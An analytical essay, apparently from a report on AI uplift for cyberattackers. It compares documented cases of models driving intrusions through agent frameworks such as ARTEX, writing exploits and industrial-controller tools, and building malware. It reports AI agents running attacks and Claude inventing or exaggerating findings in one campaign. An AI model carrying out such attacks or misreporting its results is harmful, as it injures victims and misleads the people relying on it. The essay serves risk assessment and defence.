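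The espionage group of 2025 had to build its own software to connect Claude to hacking tools, but anyone can now download a substitute. One of the first to attract criminals was HexStrike AI, which lets models such as Claude and GPT operate about 150 existing security tools. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* reports that the security company Check Point found apparent attackers discussing HexStrike on criminal forums soon after its release. HexStrike's developer, Mohammad Osama, accepted a comparison with Metasploit, but called Metasploit a static collection and said his software adapted its strategy to the target.

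The best documented of these frameworks is ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 released in July 2026. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the operator provides a target and an objective, and ARTEX divides the objective into smaller tasks for specialised AI agents. The agents use existing security tools and choose their next steps based on the results. The operator can watch on a dashboard and intervene. ARTEX therefore works at the task level, like Incalmo, but uses language models for much of what Incalmo left to ordinary programs.

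The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version continued to circulate. Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX dashboards, 1,608 of them open to the public. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and other organisations. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

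The FBI believes that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. That is plausible, but several known users weren't beginners. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists a Chinese espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, a China-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940, and a South Korean gang that stole about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX.

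In the campaigns where investigators counted victims, most targets escaped. Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or about 4%. Storm-0940 tried to enter more than 2,250 customer systems through a breach connected with the software company ConnectWise, and Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, or about 7%. (Infosecurity Magazine reports that the breach "enabled access" to all 2,250, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* and iAfrica both describe attempts.) These rates are minimums, since some victims may not have noticed. They are similar to the 4% success rate that the invented affiliate can accept because each attempt takes little effort.

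Google's investigators have found attackers using ARTEX and several similar frameworks, including CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that, according to Google, these frameworks all find and exploit simple flaws, have language models write single-use payloads on demand, and change tactics in response to results. So they, too, combine planning with writing code. Google says the speed and scale of intrusions have changed, but attackers still rely on the same methods, such as using stolen credentials and exploiting unpatched systems.

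These frameworks also make it harder to set a baseline for measuring uplift. An attacker's free tools now include software that can plan, such as ARTEX, but only when it is connected to a model. ARTEX does very little without the model, but an evaluator who includes the model in the baseline is including the AI whose effect they want to measure.

#### How autonomous the attacks are

Investigators disagree about whether fully autonomous attacks have arrived, partly because they use "autonomous" differently. Unit 42 announced on 12 November 2026 that attackers had used Cairn to "autonomously breach" semiconductor, defence and civic organisations. Four days later Google predicted that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would emerge within three to six months.

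Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes a system called exploit_agent, reported by Google, which studied software updates to find flaws, wrote exploits and ran them with no human involvement. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* presents this as the first cyberattack of its kind, but notes that it concerned finding and exploiting flaws. Somebody still had to set up the system, and Google inferred from its activity that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

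### The cases compared

| Case | Who chose targets and next steps | Existing tools | What the model wrote | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | People chose targets and approved key steps; Claude handled the work between approvals | Open-source scanners, password crackers and database tools | Custom attack payloads | Claude invented or exaggerated findings |
| FortiGate intrusions | Mass scanning found targets; the attacker followed AI-written plans | Impacket, Mimikatz, Meterpreter, scanners | Plans, a reconnaissance program, many scripts | Most attacks beyond the simplest |
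| Breaches of 14 companies | The attacker gave vague orders; Claude filled in the steps | Claude Code and Codex | Exploit code, estimates of the data's value | No sign of any profit |
| DeepSeek agent | The agent chose both | Public exploits, a search engine for exposed servers | Mainly searches and checks | Every autonomous break-in |
| The Gentlemen operator | The operator set tasks; Claude identified important servers and data | The victim's own database software | Attack commands and scripts | A firewall outage and a refusal |
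| ARTEX campaigns | The operator gives a target and goal; agents choose the steps | Existing security tools | Single-use payloads, in Google's description of such frameworks | Most targets, where investigators have counted |

Every row includes ready-made software and some planning by AI. In most cases the model also wrote code for the attack. The exception is the DeepSeek agent, which mostly ran other people's exploits and failed to break into any target. One failed session can't prove that packaged exploits are inadequate, especially as the same hacker succeeded with conventional methods. Still, none of the successful cases shows AI contributing only planning.

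People usually made the large decisions, such as whom to attack and what to do with the proceeds, while models made the small ones, such as what to scan, which password to try and where to look next. Anyone who argues that AI adds "planning" has to specify which kind of decision they mean.

### Whose records investigators get to see

Many of these logs exist because somebody was careless. The FortiGate attacker kept plans, credentials and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. The attacker in the OALABS case ran the agents on somebody else's machine, and the machine's owner copied the files. That attacker had also asked Claude to edit a résumé that included the attacker's full name. Check Point got into the databases of ten ARTEX systems because their operators had misconfigured them.

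Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* uses similar material, the prompt logs that coding agents leave on attackers' machines, and acknowledges that such research depends on attackers making mistakes. Careless attackers are probably less skilled than average, so the public record may overrepresent beginners helped by AI and underrepresent experts who cover their tracks.

An AI agent can also expose an attacker who has been careful. In Unit 42's case, the hacker had deleted exploit files and limited logging, but the Hermes agent, when asked to share files, opened the hacker's entire home directory to the internet. Attackers who give agents more freedom may therefore be more likely to be documented, which would make AI-driven attacks look more common than they are.

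The source of the logs also affects which models appear in them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models, but Talos's material included logs from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which normally run closed models. The FBI examined ARTEX systems under attackers' control and found mostly Chinese models, with DeepSeek's cheap Flash models by far the most common. Neither sample represents attackers in general.

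Unlike investigators who find a server, AI companies can see many users but only their own models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests from the hacker in the DeepSeek case and had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. In OpenAI's records alone, this would have looked like a failed attempt to misuse AI, but the hacker had used another company's model. A provider may also mistake an attacker using a stolen account for a customer.

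Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable it found and aren't typical misuse. Security companies have similar reasons to pick striking cases, and they also sell protection against the attacks they describe.

Even a complete set of prompts would understate the attacker's share of the planning. The logs record nearly everything the model did, but not what the attacker worked out before typing, discussed with a partner or did in another program. In the OALABS case, for example, the attacker had already chosen the target outside the logged session before typing "recon this".

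The logs also cannot show what an attacker would have managed without AI. AWS judges that the FortiGate campaign would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. That seems reasonable for the volume of custom scripts and the work inside victims' networks. It is less convincing for the 600 break-ins, since ordinary programs could try common passwords on exposed devices long before language models existed.

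## Where do custom tools and environment-specific commands remain the barrier?

The attacker who broke into 600 FortiGate devices had free frameworks and AI-written plans, but usually gave up on well-defended networks. Packaged tools also tend to fall short against industrial equipment, flaws with no published exploit, and applications and cloud systems that a company has customized. In these cases, an attacker may lack planning skill, execution skill or knowledge of the target, and current models supply some of these much better than others.

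### Defended networks

Defenders can download a popular attack framework, study it and set up their security products to detect it. According to Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, security tools instantly recognise SharpHound, the program that collects data for BloodHound. Running a packaged tool can therefore end the attack even if the tool works perfectly, because defenders may detect it and disconnect the machine or reset the stolen password.

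This makes execution harder than it was in most of the laboratory tests, because each step must also go unnoticed or finish before anyone responds. Planning looked like the scarce skill largely because packaged tools had made execution reliable, and those tools are less reliable by this stricter standard.

Failed attempts also stop being free. In the earlier calculation, an attacker who executes a step correctly 60% of the time and can try three times gets through about 94% of the time. Suppose that each failure now carries a 30% chance of getting the attacker thrown out. The chance of reaching another try is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the chance of getting through the step is

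0.6 + 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.28² × 0.6 ≈ 0.82

Even with perfect choices, the chance of success over eight steps falls from 59% to 19%. This matters a lot for AI agents because many work by trial and error. Happe and Cito's agents got about a third of their commands wrong and still took over accounts. But many of those invalid commands probably failed on the attacker's own machine, where no defender would have seen them, so counting them all overstates how much activity a defender could detect.

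An intruder in a defended network needs a plan with few risky steps, tools the defenders don't recognise, and some idea of what the defenders are watching. Models have made less visible progress in this area than in others. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection. The agent frameworks that criminals use have the same weakness. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google found these tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. Help Net Security reports that Google expects them to become stealthier as the tools and the models improve.

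Speed can make up for some of the noise, because an alarm is of little use if the intruder has copied the data before anyone responds. Two OpenAI models have also compromised a network that AISI had hardened, so strong defences don't stop every current model.

### Industrial control systems

Industrial control systems run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers. The devices come from many manufacturers and use their own protocols, so a Windows tool like Impacket is no help once the attacker reaches them.

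*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks from digital substations, where networked devices protect and switch the high-voltage equipment of a power grid. In 30 tasks the model had to interpret configuration files from real hardware, and in another 30 it had to analyse recorded network traffic. In the other 21, which were live, the model connected to a simulated protection device and had to explore it or change something, such as the state of a circuit breaker. For tasks that involved a change, the software checked the device's internal state instead of relying on the model's report.

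The models attempted the tasks with and without CritLayer, a set of ready-made functions for the industrial protocols. Without it, the models relied almost entirely on a shell.

| Model | Live tasks, without CritLayer | Live tasks, with CritLayer | All tasks, without CritLayer | All tasks, with CritLayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% | 69.8% | 89.4% |
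| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% | 67.9% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% | 69.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% | 36.3% | 56.5% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results, which average about 65% without CritLayer and 83% with it. The paper's text gives lower overall averages, 58.1% and 77.8%, but the gain is similar.

The models handled substation terminology and configuration files well. On live equipment, they often tried to change read-only values or failed to follow a protocol that requires messages in a strict order. Some repeated themselves when a tool failed silently or returned unfamiliar data. These were mostly failures of execution, and the ready-made functions eliminated nearly all of them for GPT-5.1.

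Packaged tools may substitute for command-level skill, but specialists have to write them first, and an attacker can't count on finding one for the equipment in a particular plant.

The result also contrasts with Incalmo's, where no model reached a target using the 19 low-level actions. A likely reason is that CritBench's tasks are short. GPT-5.1's median run took 25 seconds, which leaves little time for a plan to go wrong.

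Keppler and colleagues conclude that models still struggle to make precise changes to live systems. That is true of the smaller models, and of all five without CritLayer, but it seems inconsistent with GPT-5.1's 98%. The more serious limitation is that the model starts the benchmark with a connection to the device and instructions on what to do. A real attacker has to gain that connection, find out which device controls what, and predict how the physical equipment will respond. The simulated device also ran standard software, and manufacturers' own versions may behave differently.

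#### "Cooling Tower"

AISI's "Cooling Tower" range includes part of the attack path that CritBench leaves out. Help Net Security describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range rather than on its unusual equipment.

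AISI reported in May 2026 that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The relevance of AISI's successful runs to custom commands depends on the route the agent took. An agent that takes over an ordinary computer with the plant's control software can use that software to produce valid commands, so it needs little knowledge of the protocol. An agent that communicates with the controller directly needs much more. AISI's announcement doesn't describe the route. The runs show that a model can get from an office network to an industrial objective when nobody is defending either. That is mostly evidence that a model can carry out a long attack, and weaker evidence that it can operate unfamiliar industrial equipment.

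#### Siemens controllers

Attackers are already using AI to write tools for industrial equipment. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes attackers who target programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run machinery in factories, water systems and power plants. The attackers combined AI-written scripts with a free software library for communicating with Siemens controllers. The resulting tools can read and change a controller's memory and program.

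The agencies say AI has dramatically cut the expertise and time that such tools require. The attackers didn't have to work out the protocol because a free library already handled it. They used AI to turn that general-purpose library into a working attack tool. The targets were also easy, such as controllers that were open to the internet and had known flaws or default passwords. Siemens said the advisory contained no new vulnerabilities, according to TechCentral.ie.

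These attackers still seem to lack knowledge of the plants. The agencies describe reconnaissance and preparation, but no successful attack on a plant's operations. The agencies think the attackers are reading data from the controllers partly to understand the sites before trying to disrupt them. A model can write a program that changes a value in a controller's memory, but public documents don't show which value sets the pressure in a particular tank.

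### Flaws with no published exploit

A framework doesn't help with a flaw until someone has written an exploit for it. VulnCheck's ransomware figures showed that flaws without an exploit aren't rare.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report Anthropic's results on three tests of whether models can fill it.

| Test | What the model had to do | Claude Mythos Preview | Comparison |
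|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into full control of it | 21 of 41 | 0 for every other model in the same set-up |
| ExploitGym | Run its own code by exploiting 898 known flaws, with two hours for each | 157 of 898 | 15 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| SCONE-bench | Find and exploit flaws in 12 smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency | $35 million in simulated thefts | About $20 million for the next-best model |

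ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests whether models can exploit flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw. The benchmark checks for 16 abilities, ranging from triggering the flaw to controlling the whole program. Every model could trigger flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards got further, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get past V8's sandbox, which limits the damage from a flaw. One other model gained full control twice, but with a specially built private harness.

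In ExploitGym, the researchers switched off several of the usual protections, which made the task easier. But some of its 898 flaws can't give an attacker control. Its creators estimate that 60–70% can, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If the true share is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

The flaws in these two tests were public and already patched, so the tests measure whether a model can write an exploit once it knows where the flaw is. An attacker who has read about a flaw but finds no Metasploit module for it is in the same position. SCONE-bench is closer to an attack on an unknown flaw, because the model must also find the flaw. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but ExploitBench's creators checked Anthropic's results on their benchmark.

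Writing an exploit is about as command-level as an attacker's work gets, so an assessor can't ignore command-level skill in these cases. An exploit also needs a plan for turning one small error into control of a program, but in at least one case experts already had the plan and were put off by the difficulty of carrying it out. The public exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, had already discussed the approach it used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had quickly dismissed it as too complex.

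#### How large the advance was

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, so Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploit development was real and large.

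It was less sure about finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after some companies had received Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

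Exploit development is the skill that matters to an attacker who waits for others to announce flaws. Newer models are strong at it too, as Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed.

The Next Web reports that in May 2026 Google disclosed an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. The group planned to use it on many victims at once, but Google discovered the flaw before they could and worked with the vendor to fix it.

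### Bespoke applications and cloud systems

A company that writes its own application can create flaws that exist nowhere else, so nobody will have packaged an exploit for them. Cloud services are standard, but each company decides which users and programs can reach which data, so a dangerous combination of permissions may also be unique to one company. Even a published exploit can depend on local settings, which is why the DeepSeek agent failed against n8n.

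AISI tested several models on a system of this kind, its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, run on a separate copy of the platform with no real data. AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and the models had to reach information that such a researcher shouldn't see.

The models found several serious weaknesses that AISI hadn't known about. It cost less than £150 for one model to find a five-step attack that led to other researchers' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

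Planning a route along that path required detailed knowledge of how AISI had set up its permissions, and the models got much of it by exploring the live system. When AISI instead had a model review the source code, it produced the largest number of alarming reports. Many were harmless because, for example, another part of the system already prevented the attack or the engineers had accepted the risk on purpose. Experienced staff took a long time to sort them.

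The security company XBOW came to a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. XBOW found that the model was exceptionally good at reading code, but losing access to the running system hurt its results more than losing the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code.

An active defender makes it riskier for a model to learn about its target by trying things. In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the agent's activity, but a more advanced one flagged its repeated attempts to take on other identities and some unexpected traffic. Whether a company detects this kind of exploration could therefore depend on its alerting system.

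The same pattern appeared in a real intrusion that the incident-response company Sygnia investigated. According to The Hacker News, an attacker with AI assistance went from first access to broad control of a large Amazon cloud environment in about 72 hours. The attacker seemed to work out quickly what each new key gave access to and how to use it. Sygnia found no new malware or previously unknown flaws, and every action matched a familiar technique. The attacker had to adapt these techniques to one company's systems, and Sygnia's account suggests that AI made this much faster.

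### Why most intrusions need none of this

Defenders of the argument about frameworks can accept all of this but treat these cases as exceptions. Sophos's figures and Google's findings on AI agents both suggest that stolen credentials and known flaws are usually enough. If these methods keep working, a model that can write a browser exploit adds little for most attackers.

Anthropic's ranking of attackers supports this reply. Anthropic gave the 2025 espionage campaign the maximum risk score of 100, although the group behind it used about as many techniques as attackers rated medium risk. Anthropic says the campaign stood out for how the attackers used an AI agent to orchestrate those techniques.

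For a criminal who can simply move on to an easier victim, the hard cases hardly matter.

The reply is strong on the number of intrusions but weaker on harm. Somebody who wants to disrupt a particular power company can't pick another victim, and one successful attack could do more damage than hundreds of ordinary thefts. The statistics also describe a period when custom tools were expensive. If AI makes them much cheaper, attackers may build them for targets that weren't worth the trouble before, and the uplift could be largest against targets that existing frameworks handle poorly.

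### Custom tools at a lower price

#### A script from a chatbot

Huntress investigated a small example in June 2026. An attacker used stolen credentials to get into a company's Windows server and, within minutes, ran a custom script that mapped the company's Active Directory. The script listed users, computers and groups, then produced a neatly formatted report of its results.

Huntress has little doubt that a chatbot wrote the script. Its title included "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker had pasted errors back into the chat until the chatbot fixed them. The code tried five ways to find the server that manages the directory, and it still contained a placeholder server name that the attacker hadn't replaced.

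That forgotten placeholder suggests that the attacker barely read the code. AI had supplied the command-level skill, but the script did nothing that free tools couldn't already do. Its advantage was that it was new to security products, but it was noisy, and Huntress could reconstruct it from the victim's logs and identify what it did by its behaviour. Later in the same intrusion, the attacker went back to a well-known packaged tool. This is evidence that custom tools now take very little effort to make, but not that this one got the attacker any further than BloodHound would have.

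#### From a patch to an attack

The exploit_agent system that Google found tries to produce exploits that no framework has yet. It compares a program's code before and after a fix to identify the flaw. It could therefore attack many products that Metasploit's volunteers never write exploits for.

It is unclear how well the system works. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google doesn't say how many victims there were. The server held stolen data, but Google doesn't link the data to any particular exploit the system wrote. The server also held ordinary password-guessing scripts, so the attacker may have stolen the data in a more conventional way.

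Many exploits that AI writes also don't work. Help Net Security reports that after the developers of PHP, a language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that did nothing. A person has to test each one, but a system that runs its own exploits can discard the failures automatically. These failures have almost no consequences for the attacker on undefended targets, but each one gives a company that watches its logs another warning.

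#### A framework in a week

AI can also build the framework itself. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes a command-and-control framework for Linux and cloud systems that one person probably developed with an AI coding assistant. The developer had the AI write a detailed plan, then the code. The plan assigned more than 30 weeks of work to three teams. The earliest planning document dates from 27 November 2025, and by 4 December the framework worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code, compared with about 8,000 in Incalmo.

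These numbers don't show that AI made the work 30 times faster, because the AI also wrote the 30-week schedule and nobody measured how long human teams would have taken. Lines of code are also a poor measure of what a program can do, especially when a model wrote them. But a week is very little time for one person to produce a working framework. To check how this was possible, Check Point gave the recovered plans to a model, which began to produce code much like the original.

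VoidLink's developer was probably not a beginner. Testing, integration and changes to the plan remained human work, and Check Point presents the case as an example of what AI can do for a capable malware author. But the evidence for the developer's skill is weaker than it looks. Check Point Research's first report on VoidLink, based only on the program itself, credited the attacker with in-depth knowledge of operating systems. Check Point later concluded that AI had written nearly all of the program, so investigators can no longer safely infer a skilled author from sophisticated code.

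There is also little evidence of what VoidLink achieved against victims. The samples that Check Point found in December 2025 looked like unfinished versions rather than a tool in wide use, so the case is mainly evidence of how much work it takes to build a framework.

A baseline of existing tools may already include software that AI wrote, and evaluators may not be able to tell. Check Point Research says the finished program often shows no sign of AI's involvement. The investigators discovered AI's role in VoidLink only because the developer had left the planning documents on an exposed server.
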